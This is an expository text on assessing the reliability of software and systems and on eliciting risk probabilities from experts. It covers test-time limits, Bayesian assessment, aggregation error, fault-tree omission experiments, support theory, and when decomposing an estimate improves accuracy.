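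Testers can run some systems faster than they operate in service. If a program receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the million-year test shrinks to 16 months. But a flight control system handles ten or more inputs every second, so testers can't run it much faster than it operates in flight.

The remaining shortcut is to look inside the system and use N-version programming. Butler and Finelli calculate that if three versions each fail once in a million executions, run once a second and fail independently, two or more will fail together about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the probability of failure in any given hour could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100. To narrow that range, testers must measure how often two versions fail together. The system can meet its target only if that joint rate is no higher than the target,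 so measuring it takes as long as testing the whole system.

A century of testing could even mislead testers. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures happen once in ten million hours, 100 years would most likely pass without a joint failure. Testers who took this as proof that the versions fail independently would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

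Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion by asking how long a program will go on working. For an observer with no prior opinion, the probability that a program which has run for *t*₀ hours without failure will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A thousand hours of operation without failure give even odds that the system will run for another thousand without failure, so even odds on a billion hours require a billion failure-free hours. An observer who can test for only a thousand hours but wants even odds on a million must have been almost that confident before the test began.

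### Starting from something other than ignorance

If confidence in a system must come mostly from prior belief, one response is to look for good grounds for that belief. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a company's record could provide them. If a development method has produced *n* successful products out of *n*, an observer with no other information should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that probability is about 92%, well short of near-certainty.

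Still, a well-founded belief that a system is safe can greatly reduce the testing needed. The RAND Corporation used the reasoning behind the rule of three to calculate that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) redid the calculation in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, using *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only what they can defend, for example 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. Here the worst case is that the remaining 10% falls on a car only slightly less safe than a human driver, because that shortfall is the hardest to detect by driving. The requirement then falls to 69 million miles, but it rises to 476 million if the assessor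 starts with only 10% confidence.

The method also gives the extra mileage needed after a software update. Suppose the developer updates the car after it has driven its 69 million miles. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the car needs another 19 million failure-free miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the original version did. This is because the assessor's strong belief in a hundredfold margin applied to the old version, while the belief that the new one is probably no worse is weaker.

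Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, start from the possibility that the software contains no dangerous faults at all. If that has probability *c*, and faulty software would fail on any given flight with probability *f*, the chance of *n* flights without a software failure is

*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as flights accumulate, but the first does not. Confidence of 99% that the software is faultless therefore gives at least a 99% chance of no software failure over the whole life of an aircraft type, perhaps a billion flights. There might be only about a thousand test flights before certification. These guard against the case in which the software does have faults, and they need only support confidence in the first six months of service with a small fleet. Experience from those months then supports confidence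 in the next six, with a larger fleet.

Rushby and colleagues think this explains how aviation certification already works. It gets around the rule of three, but the 99% has to come from looking inside the system, at its requirements, design and code. It is hard to say what examination would justify that figure. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail.

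Engineers can also design a system so that they need to prove less about any one piece of software. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidance in 1993 did not let analysts assume a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, which pushed designers towards separate, redundant safety mechanisms. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* likewise recommends keeping the number of interacting components small enough that an analyst can model them.

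Twenty years after the original argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that its basic message still held. Cheap, fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but this shifted the doubt to the test equipment and the method for judging whether each answer is correct. They also said they had not set a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. How much anyone can show depends on the system and on how much evidence they have the resources to collect.

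All these calculations are sensitive to how the tests relate to one another. A thousand near copies of one test provide little more evidence than that test alone, and Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, report that even small departures from independence can matter a great deal. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes how a long enough run of tests without failures can lower some assessors' confidence in the software, because it begins to suggest that the tests are repeating one another. This doesn't happen if the assessor had already given the software some chance of being faultless, since that would also explain the run.

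### How often each part runs

Even a perfectly independent series of tests measures reliability under only one *operational profile*, a numerical description of how people will use a system, such as how often they call on each function. Littlewood and Strigini call it a truism that the same operating system is far more reliable at some sites than at others. In 1993 they knew of no way to convert a failure rate measured under one profile into a rate for another.

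*Architecture-based* models estimate a program's reliability by combining the reliability of each module with the probability that control passes from one module to another. *Software Reliability Estimation under Uncertainty* (Goševa-Popstojanova and Kamavaram, 2004) contrasts them with black-box models, such as the reliability growth models above, which treat a program as a single block.

For example, suppose every job begins in a module that reads the input and works 99.9% of the time. Then 90% of jobs go to a routine module, which also works 99.9% of the time, and 10% go to an emergency module that works only 95% of the time. The reliability of the program is

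0.999 × (0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.993

so about 0.7% of jobs fail. A black-box test with the same mix of jobs would give the same answer for less effort. But suppose that in a crisis half the jobs go to the emergency module. The failure rate rises to 2.6%, although nobody has changed a line of code. An analyst with the model can work that out beforehand, while one with only the black-box record would have to test again with the new mix.

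Real programs also contain loops. A module that works on 99.9% of its runs but runs 100 times in each job will cause nearly 10% of jobs to fail. To handle loops, Goševa-Popstojanova and Kamavaram treat the program as a *Markov chain*, in which the next module depends only on the current one, and add up the probabilities of every route from the start to a correct output.

Another advantage of the approach is that it requires only a model of the system. KIT's *Reliability Prediction for Component-based Software Architectures* recommends using it before all the code exists, to compare designs and to find the parts that reliability depends on most.

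This approach needs many inputs, and many of them are guesses. If a module has never failed in testing, the simplest estimate of its reliability is exactly 1, which is not credible. Goševa-Popstojanova and Kamavaram therefore treat the module reliabilities and the operational profile as uncertain and calculate how uncertain the estimate of system reliability is.

Their method does not deal with errors in the structure. Littlewood and Strigini note that models of this kind usually assume that control moves between modules as the designer planned, so they leave out cases in which it goes elsewhere. *Empirical analysis of software reliability*, a thesis on large open-source programs, found that a significant number of failures came from faults in more than one component, which existing models assumed did not happen. A black-box test would count both kinds of failure without anyone having to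 foresee them.

### When the parts and the whole disagree

Suppose a new system has passed ten tests and the analyst knows nothing else about it. The (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) formula gives an 11/12 chance that it will pass the next test, so the chance of failure is 8%. The analyst then divides the system into ten parts, all of which have to work, and starts with no opinion about any of them. Each part has also passed ten tests, so each has an 11/12 chance of passing the next. The chance that all ten pass is (11/12)¹⁰, or 42%, so the chance of failure rises to 58%.

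Both calculations use the same evidence but have different starting points. If an analyst with no opinion about ten separate parts gives each an even chance of working, the chance that all ten work is only 1 in 1,024, which amounts to a strong opinion about the whole system. Mosleh and Bier (1992), in *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation*, warned about this kind of effect when analysts still regarded the depth of decomposition as largely a matter of judgment. They showed that both the depth and how the parts were recombined could change an estimate significantly.

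An analyst can avoid the contradiction by deriving the prior for the whole system from the priors for its parts. Even then, updating the parts and updating the whole can give different answers. Suppose cooling water passes through a pump and then a new valve. The pump is known from long experience to fail on one start in ten. (The numbers are large to keep the arithmetic simple.) The valve has a 10% chance of coming from a bad batch, in which case it sticks half the time. Otherwise it never sticks. Before any test, the system has a 0.145 probability of failing.

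The system then fails its first test. With a bad valve it would fail with probability 0.55, and with a good one 0.1. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a bad valve rises to 0.1 × 0.55 / 0.145, or 38%. An analyst who can see which part failed gets a different answer:

| What the analyst learns | Chance of a bad valve | Chance of failure next time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system failed | 38% | 27% |
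| The pump failed, so no water reached the valve | 10% | 14.5% |
| The pump worked and the valve stuck | 100% | 55% |

The gap between the system-level answer and the component-level answer is called the *aggregation error*. The name is a little misleading, because 27% is the right answer for someone who knows only that the system failed. That figure is the average of the other two answers, weighted by how likely each explanation is. Johnson (2010), in *Bayesian aggregation error?*, argues that Bayesian models would be faulty only if such differences did not exist. That seems right here, because an analyst who has read the maintenance log should reach a different conclusion from one who hasn't.

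The two answers would have agreed if the system had passed the test, because it works only if both the pump and the valve work. With redundant parts, the answers can differ even when the system passes. If one of two parallel pumps fails, the cooling still works, so a record of the whole system shows a success and leaves out the pump failure, which a record of the parts would include as a warning.

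For the answers to agree whatever the data turn out to be, the priors have to meet a very strict condition, which Azaiez (2009), in *Aggregation in Decision Problems*, gives for parts that operate one after another. The prior for each part must be a beta distribution, which works like an imaginary earlier record of *c* successes and *d* failures. The imaginary successes of each part must also equal the imaginary trials of the next:

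*c*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ₊₁ + *d*ᵢ₊₁

Everything the analyst believes about the parts must look as if it came from one earlier series of tests on the whole system. Knowledge about pumps and valves comes from other plants and from manufacturers, so it almost never meets this condition.

The disagreement can be large enough to change a decision. Azaiez describes a firm where four experts consider each request in turn and any of them can reject it, which is mathematically the same as four parts in series. The experts approve two requests out of six. Based on that total alone, the estimated chance of approval is 22.4%. Given which experts rejected the other four, the estimate could be from 19.1% to 26.7%. If the firm drops requests with less than a 25% chance of approval, it could drop a request based on the total that it would keep based on the detailed record.

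*Aggregation Error in Bayesian Analysis of Reliability Systems* describes a choice between a cheap system-level analysis that may mislead and a more accurate component-level analysis that may cost too much. But the component-level analysis is more accurate only if the analyst combines the components correctly. In the 1,000 starts of the cooling system, each pump would stop about ten times. An analyst who updated the pumps separately would confirm their failure probability of 0.01 and, by assuming independence, would keep estimating a probability of 0.0001 that both fail. More data on single pumps would only make the analyst more confident in that estimate, but the four failures of the whole system would show that it was too low.

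## How does listing or omitting causes change the probabilities people give?

Many of the numbers in a risk model are estimates from people who know the system, not figures from tests or maintenance logs. These people usually make their estimates while looking at a list of causes that an analyst has already drawn up. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how much such lists affect the estimates, and one of the earliest experiments used a fault tree.

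### A car that will not start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave people a fault tree of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the engine would not start, and divided those delays among the branches. Participants were told that the named branches probably did not cover everything.

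Two further groups saw trees from which the experimenters had removed three branches. The missing problems still stop cars, so those delays now belonged under "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers, shown here as percentages:

| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29 people) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26 people) |
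| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| *What "all other" should have been* | | *46.8* | *61.1* |

The figures in the last row come from adding the missing branches' shares to the 7.8% that the first group gave to "all other problems". The students in the middle column should have assigned about 47 delays to that category, but they assigned 14.

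They answered almost exactly as if the missing branches did not exist. If they had forgotten that cars have starting and ignition systems, and had divided the 100 delays among the remaining branches in the same proportions as the first group, they would have given 43 to the battery, 32 to fuel, 12 to the engine and 13 to "other". They actually gave 43, 31, 12 and 14. The students in the last column did slightly better. They would have given 17 to "other" if they had completely forgotten the missing branches, and they gave 23, which is still far below 61.

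The experimenters repeated the test with professional mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average. Thirteen saw the full tree and gave 6% to "other". Sixteen saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches and gave 21.5% to "other", when they should have given 44%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which seems a little harsh. If the mechanics had forgotten the missing branches, they would have given about 10%, so they made up about a third of the gap between 10% and 44%. Students who saw the same tree made up almost none of the gap. The groups were small, though, and the mechanics still left out half of what belonged under "other".

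The groups' estimates conflict, but we can't tell from these figures which group was right, because the benchmark is another group's opinion rather than a breakdown service's records. The people who saw the full tree may also have been wrong about ignition systems.

A second study found the same pattern. People who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason. This effect on the top event matters more for risk assessment than the effect on how people divided the probability among its causes.

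The experimenters also varied how the tree presented the causes it included. The amount of detail under each branch made little difference. People who saw only a branch's name could judge quite accurately how troublesome it would look with all its causes listed. But splitting a branch in two raised people's estimates. When the ignition system was divided into separate branches for ignition and distribution, people attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems. At that rate, the 14% of failures attributed to ignition in the full tree would become nearly 19%.

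### Why the missing causes stay missing

The obvious explanation is *availability*, the tendency to judge something to be common if examples come to mind easily. Slovic and colleagues describe people who thought homicide killed about as many Americans as strokes did, when strokes killed about 11 times as many. A branch labelled "all other problems" brings far fewer faults to mind than one labelled "ignition system".

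There are two other possible explanations. A cause can be *ambiguous*, so that people who think of it put it under a listed branch. For example, they might put a corroded cable between the battery and the starter under "battery" if the tree has no branch for the starting system. People may also find the tree *credible* and assume that whoever drew it would have included any important cause, in which case a low probability for "other" is a sensible inference.

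Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations: availability, ambiguity and credibility. They gave participants cover stories that made the tree more or less credible, and separately observed which causes people could think of and how they sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and ambiguity made the estimates worse wherever the tree's designer had not removed it. Credibility explained none of the shortfall, even though participants had clear ideas of what a credible fault tree should look like. Experts who distrust a tree can therefore still fail to think of what is missing from it.

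In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the domain were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but neither group adjusted fully. This partial benefit of knowledge fits the mechanics' results better than the phrase "almost as insensitive" does.

### Probabilities of descriptions

In ordinary probability theory, an event has one probability however anyone describes it. Tversky and Koehler dropped that assumption in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, which the theory calls hypotheses, and that each description has some amount of *support*, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true and not B is

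P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where *s* stands for support. The important assumption concerns *unpacking*, which means replacing a general description with a list of what it includes. Unpacking a description generally increases its support, because the list reminds people of possibilities or makes them more vivid. "Death due to an accident" and "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident" describe the same event, but the longer version tends to get a higher probability.

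Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested how listing more diagnoses changed the probabilities given by 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen, whose last period had been four weeks earlier. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half's list also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Both groups knew that the patient had only one condition and that the probabilities should add to 100%.

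With the short list, the doctors gave "none of the above" a probability of 50%. With the long list, they gave the same set of diseases 69% in total, and the probability of gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. Ignorance of the unlisted diseases probably doesn't explain the change, since the doctors had surely all heard of appendicitis. In the formula's terms, the diseases outside the first two had as much support as those two when one phrase covered them all (50 to 50), and more than twice as much when three of them were named (69 to 31).

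In that example the list may have jogged their memories. Redelmeier and colleagues also found the effect where there was nothing to forget. They described a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv, and asked each for the probability of one outcome:

| Outcome | Average probability |
| --- | --- |
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
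| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen to the man, but the probabilities add up to 164%. Each group gave too much weight to the outcome it was asked about and too little to the unnamed alternatives. Each group's estimate was also higher than the frequency reported in the medical literature, so here the estimates were inaccurate as well as inconsistent with each other.

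The probabilities add up to more than 100% only when the alternative lumps several possibilities together. Redelmeier and colleagues gave the case to 149 medical students and asked half for the probability that the patient would survive the hospital stay and half for the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. This counts against the explanation that people give higher probabilities because being asked about an outcome suggests it isn't very unlikely, since the same thing should then happen with only two outcomes. The Tel Aviv physicians had also been told that colleagues were judging other outcomes, which gave them less reason to make that inference.

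Unpacking can change people's actions as well as their beliefs. In another of these experiments, medical students read about a woman with lupus who had a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% of them recommended a brain scan. When it also mentioned four more serious possibilities, 32% did. But unpacking doesn't reliably change actions. In *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026), a paper on travel, it raised people's estimates of carbon dioxide emissions but had no direct effect on switching.

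### When a list lowers the number

People sometimes give an event a lower probability when its description is longer, which support theory in its original form rules out. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) varied whether the listed examples were typical of the category. Listing typical examples had no effect on the judged probability, but listing atypical ones reduced it. People give a higher probability to "death from a natural cause" than to "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause", probably because they picture the whole category in terms of the atypical examples.

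This contradicts the Stanford result less directly than it may seem to, because the tasks differed. The doctors gave a separate probability for each disease, and the researchers added them up. In the experiments with atypical examples, people gave one probability for the entire description. Separate probabilities usually add up to too much, but Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, report conditions under which people's probabilities for a set of alternatives add up to less than 100%, even though exactly one of the alternatives must be true.

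Giving a cause such as appendicitis its own box in a fault tree is likely to raise the total probability. Writing a few exotic examples next to "other causes", such as a meteorite or a swarm of jellyfish in the water intake, could lower the probability an expert gives that box.

### A pull towards equal shares

The number of categories itself affects the probabilities people give. Fox and Clemen showed in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* that people's probabilities lean towards an even split across whatever categories the analyst has chosen, which they call *partition dependence*. They suggest that people start from an "ignorance prior", which gives every category the same probability, and then adjust it too little to reflect what they know.

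A simple formula captures the idea. If someone really believes that a branch has probability *b*, and the tree has *n* branches, the answer they give is

*w* × *b* + (1 − *w*) × 1/*n*

where *w* is the weight they put on their own belief. Take a person who believes that ignition problems cause 14% of starting failures, and suppose *w* is 0.6. As one branch out of seven, ignition gets 0.6 × 14% + 0.4 × 14.3%, or about 14%. Split into two branches out of eight, it gets 0.6 × 14% + 0.4 × 25%, or about 18%. That is a rise of roughly 30%, as in the car experiment. The weight of 0.6 is chosen here to reproduce that result and is not a measurement, but it suggests that a moderate pull towards equal shares would be enough to produce it.

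The pull towards equal shares can't explain the answers for the pruned trees. The first pruned tree had four boxes, so an equal share for "other" was 25%, and the consistent answer was 47%. Someone pulled from the consistent answer towards an equal share would have said something in between, but the students said 14%. They seem not to have considered the missing causes when forming their beliefs, so the two biases need different remedies.

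Partition dependence should matter most for rare causes, because an equal share is furthest from their true share. With *w* at 0.6, a cause that someone believes accounts for one failure in 1,000 would get about 5% if it had one of eight boxes. An engineer with good records would be unlikely to make so large an error. But risk assessments include many rare events without good records, and giving each one a box encourages experts to treat their probabilities as more similar than they are.

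### What the layout does to a risk estimate

A tree's layout can therefore change the estimate even when the evidence about the system stays the same. The direction of the error depends on how the analyst uses the numbers. If experts divide a fixed total among the branches, as in the car experiment, omitting some branches inflates the shares of the rest. The battery's share rose from 26% to 43%, and a manufacturer relying on the second figure might spend money on better batteries when it should have looked at the ignition.

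If experts instead estimate each branch's probability separately and the analyst adds the estimates at an OR gate, nothing ensures that the total is correct. Missing branches make it too low, and dividing the remaining branches more finely tends to make it too high. These errors would cancel only by chance. If adding a level of detail raises the total, the analyst cannot tell from the rise alone whether the new level revealed a real contributor, such as the shared power supply, or only gave experts more items to estimate. Surveys that ask about AI risks category by category have the same problem.

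Listing or omitting causes mostly doesn't affect the probabilities of basic events with solid data. If a pump's failure probability comes from data on thousands of pumps, it doesn't depend on how many boxes are in the diagram. Probabilities that rest on judgment are more susceptible, and the one for "other causes" is the most susceptible because, by definition, nobody has written down what that category contains. Kaplan and Garrick's proposal to end the list of scenarios with an "other" row is still good, but the person who fills in that row will probably give it too low a probability. In the car experiment, the right answer was about two to three times as large as the one people gave. It would be unwise to use that ratio as a correction factor for reactors, because starting and ignition systems were familiar to most drivers and certainly to mechanics. People are even less likely to think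 of a missing cause that nobody has ever encountered.

A long list of possible failures can also alarm people, even when each failure is unlikely. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who defends a plan to bury nuclear waste in a salt bed by going through the ways it could leak and explaining why each is improbable. The audience may leave more worried because they hadn't known so much could go wrong. The engineer who drew the fault tree tends to worry too little, because any route left off it is easy to forget.

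### Remedies

The easiest remedy for an omitted branch is to name it, though this works only for causes that somebody can think of. People in the car experiment could judge a named branch about as well without its details, so an analyst who is short of time should probably add more categories to the list rather than more detail to each one.

An analyst might ask experts to think of further causes before they put a number on "other". However, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who had to list more causes gave *lower* shares to "all other problems" than people who had to list fewer. Producing a long list was hard, and people asked for one seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that other problems were uncommon. In further experiments, this feeling of difficulty influenced people who knew little about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the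 causes they had recalled. The exercise therefore makes more sense with experts, and it may be better to ask anyone else for only two or three causes.

Redelmeier and colleagues recommend that doctors compare possibilities at a similar level of detail, instead of comparing one specific disease with everything else combined. They also suggest unpacking the alternatives to the diagnosis a doctor favours, to reduce overconfidence. Their data show that this would change the probabilities doctors give, but they did not test whether it would make doctors more accurate, and they say there is no simple way to eliminate the effect. Other experiments have tested whether estimates built up from parts are closer to the truth.

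Asking for frequencies may help a little. According to *Support Theory*, the sum of the estimates for the parts exceeds the estimate for the whole by less when people estimate how often something happens than when they give a probability. But Fischhoff and colleagues had already asked about 100 delayed trips, and people still overlooked the missing branches. The wording of a frequency question can also matter a great deal. Slovic and colleagues report that people asked directly for the death rate from influenza put it at 393 per 100,000 cases. Others, told that 80 million people catch it each year and asked how many die, gave an average answer equivalent to 6 per 100,000. The actual rate was 1 per 100,000. The two wordings produced answers that differed by a factor of more than 60, a much larger effect than the 30% from splitting a branch.

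Analysts may be able to correct for partition dependence by subtracting one answer from another. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* starts from a model like the formula above, in which each answer mixes what the person believes with a prior that treats the possibilities alike. Subtracting one answer from another cancels the prior. Suppose an expert believes that a pump has a 20% chance of failing within ten years and a 50% chance of failing within twenty. Each question has two possible answers, so the prior is one half for both. With *w* at 0.6, the expert would say 32% and 50%, a difference of 18 points. This is *w* times the 30-point difference between the expert's beliefs, so the analyst can recover the 30 points if there is some way to estimate *w*.

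An analyst can test whether a tree's structure affects experts' estimates by adapting the car experiment, giving half the experts the full tree and the other half a version with several branches merged or removed. If the two groups give different probabilities for the same causes, the size of the difference roughly measures how much the estimates depend on how the tree is drawn.

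## When does combining estimates of the parts beat estimating the whole?

The way an analyst draws a tree can shift the probabilities experts give, but an estimate built from those probabilities may still be closer to the truth than a guess at the whole. Whether it is closer depends mostly on how large the errors in the parts are and how they combine.

### Errors in a product

Suppose an accident can happen only if four things go wrong, and an analyst asks an expert how likely the accident is. Suppose also that when the expert estimates the whole probability directly, the estimate is typically off by a factor of ten in either direction. The four parts are easier to judge, so the expert is typically off by only a factor of three on each.

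If the expert put all four parts too high by a factor of three, the product would be 81 times too high. More probably some will be too high and others too low, and those errors partly cancel. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which makes the typical result easy to calculate. Let *s* be the typical error (the standard deviation) in the logarithm of one factor. With *n* factors, the typical error in the logarithm of the product is

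*s* × √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is the correlation between the errors in any two factors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

In base-10 logarithms, a factor of three is 0.477. If the errors are uncorrelated, the square root is 2, so the product's error is 0.954, or a factor of 9, which is slightly better than the guess at the whole. If the correlation is 0.5, the square root is 3.16 and the product is off by a factor of about 32, which is much worse. The two methods break even at a correlation of only about 0.03.

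Real errors are probably more correlated than that, because one person often makes all the estimates, and someone who is too optimistic about the pumps is likely to be too optimistic about the valves. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) gives an example in which two factors are each 20% too high, which makes their product 44% too high. Analysts may be able to lower the correlation by asking a different expert about each part or using records for some parts.

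The more parts there are, the more accurate each one has to be. The table gives the largest typical error each part can have if the product is to match a direct guess that is off by a factor of ten:

| Number of parts | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | factor of 5.1 | factor of 3.8 |
| 4 | factor of 3.2 | factor of 2.1 |
| 10 | factor of 2.1 | factor of 1.4 |

An expert who breaks the accident into ten steps has to estimate each step's probability to within about a factor of two, even if the errors are unrelated.

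### Errors in a sum

Errors in the parts matter less when the parts are added together. Suppose a total has ten equal parts and the estimate of each is typically off by 50%. If the errors are unrelated, the total is typically off by √10 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 parts out of ten, or about 16%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the total is off by about 37%. If they always move together, it is off by 50%, the same percentage as each part.

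In a fault tree, the analyst multiplies probabilities at AND gates and adds them at OR gates, so equally good judgments give a better answer at an OR gate. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* likewise warns that products are especially sensitive to correlated errors.

But errors in a sum cancel substantially only if the parts are similar in size. In the cooling system with the shared power supply, that supply accounted for 98.9% of the risk. If its probability is wrong by 50%, the total is wrong by nearly 50%, even if every other estimate is exact.

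Ravinder (1992), in *Random Error in Holistic Evaluations and Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, tested additive decomposition on a different kind of judgment, in which people rate an option on several attributes and add the weighted ratings. Decomposition measurably improved the judgments, but the number of attributes did not significantly affect the random error.

### Small biases over many steps

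A consistent bias across the parts can't cancel out the way unrelated errors can. Suppose an outcome requires seven steps, each with a true probability of 0.9, and a forecaster judges each to be 0.8. Few people would notice that mistake in any one step, but multiplying the seven estimates gives 0.21, when the right answer is 0.48.

Forecasters often multiply the probabilities of steps, and one well-known argument about AI catastrophe does this. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a short forum review, lists several critics who argue that the method reliably underestimates the probability of events. They are probably right about chains of likely steps, but the method can overestimate the probability when the steps are unlikely. Experiments on partition dependence suggest that people lean towards giving each possible answer an equal share of the probability, which is 50% for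 a yes-or-no step. A forecaster who gives 50% a quarter of the weight, and the true probability the rest, would estimate 80% for a step with a true probability of 90%, and 20% for a step with a true probability of 10%. Over seven steps with a true probability of 10% each, the product of the estimates would be 128 times too high.

A product can also be too low because the outcome doesn't need every step. Multiplying the seven numbers gives the probability of only one route to the outcome. If the outcome could also happen without step four, the analyst has to add the probability of it happening that way.

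### Steps that depend on earlier steps

The probability of each step should be conditional on all the earlier steps having happened, because the steps may not be independent. For the same reason, an analyst can't multiply the failure probabilities of two pumps that share a power supply to get the probability that both fail. A flood that reaches a power plant may also bring down the power lines and disable the backup generator.

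The outcome of an earlier step can also be evidence about later steps, even if it does nothing to cause them. Suppose a new valve design has to pass seven tests. The engineer thinks the design is equally likely to be good, with a 0.95 chance of passing each test, or flawed, with a 0.65 chance. Its chance of passing any particular test is therefore 0.8, and 0.8⁷ is 21%. The real chance of passing all seven is the average of 0.95⁷ and 0.65⁷, or 37%. Although 0.8 is correct for each test taken alone, using it for every step ignores the evidence from earlier passes. A design that has already passed six tests is probably a good one, so the engineer should give it a 92% chance of passing the seventh.

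Conditional judgments are harder to make than they look, and people may not make them well enough for decomposition to improve the estimate. In *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability* (Wright, Saunders and Ayton, 1988), 36 people forecast real-world events. For compound events, the researchers compared people's direct forecasts with probabilities calculated from their judgments of the separate steps. The calculated probabilities were no better *calibrated* than the direct forecasts, and no better at separating the events that happened from those that didn't. (Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.)

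Conditional probabilities can be more useful in an average than in a chain. The chance that a pump fails this winter might depend on whether the winter is severe. If a severe winter has probability *b*, and the pump fails with probability *x* in a severe winter and *y* in a mild one, the overall probability is

*bx* + (1 − *b*)*y*

If the errors in the three judgments are unrelated, the square of the error in the result is approximately

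*b*²*e*ₓ² + (1 − *b*)²*e*ᵧ² + (*x* − *y*)²*e*ᵦ²

where each *e* is the typical error in one judgment. Suppose all three judgments, and also a direct judgment of the overall probability, are typically off by 10 percentage points. With *b* = 0.5, *x* = 0.4 and *y* = 0.2, the combined estimate is off by about 7.3 points, so decomposition reduces the error by 27%. But if *x* is 0.9 and *y* is 0.1, the result depends heavily on the weather forecast, and the combined estimate is off by 10.7 points, slightly worse than the direct one.

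Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, developed a general method for comparing decomposed and direct probability estimates. They used a measurement model from psychological testing to derive the random error of a decomposed probability from the characteristics of the component judgments, and expressed the benefit as a percentage change from direct assessment. Their model covers random error, the part of an answer that might be different if the analyst asked again next week, but not bias. Decomposition could therefore make an expert who always underestimates pump failures more consistent without making them more accurate.

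In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions both directly and through conditional probabilities that the researchers then combined. The combined answers were more accurate than the direct ones, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. This seems to conflict with Wright and colleagues' result, but the arithmetic may explain part of the difference, because averaging reduces random errors while multiplying accumulates them. An analyst can also use more than two conditions, such as mild, normal and severe winters. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) examines how the number of conditions affects forecast precision. Extra conditions should help only while people can still say something useful about each one.

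### Postcards, tobacco and Polaroid film

The best-known experiments use quantities from almanacs instead of probabilities, because the experimenters can look up the right answer. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested 151 students at the Wharton School in three groups. About half of each group estimated quantities directly, and the rest estimated parts that the experimenters had chosen. One quantity was the number of packs of Polaroid colour film used in the United States in 1970. Its parts were the population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those families with a Polaroid, the number of packs each owner used, and the share of film that was in colour.

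They measured accuracy with an *error ratio*, the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller, so a perfect answer scores 1. These are the median error ratios for each group that answered the question:

| Quantity | Correct answer | Direct | Decomposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US families | 57 million | 1.3, 1.4 | 1.3, 1.2 |
| High school dropouts in a year | 2.69 million | 5.3, 5.4, 5.9 | 2.2, 2.3, 6.0 |
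| Packs of Polaroid colour film | 51 million | 21.1, 10.2, 5.1 | 2.1, 7.0, 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced | 1.8 billion | 103.2, 18.0, 9.0 | 2.1, 7.4, 5.7 |
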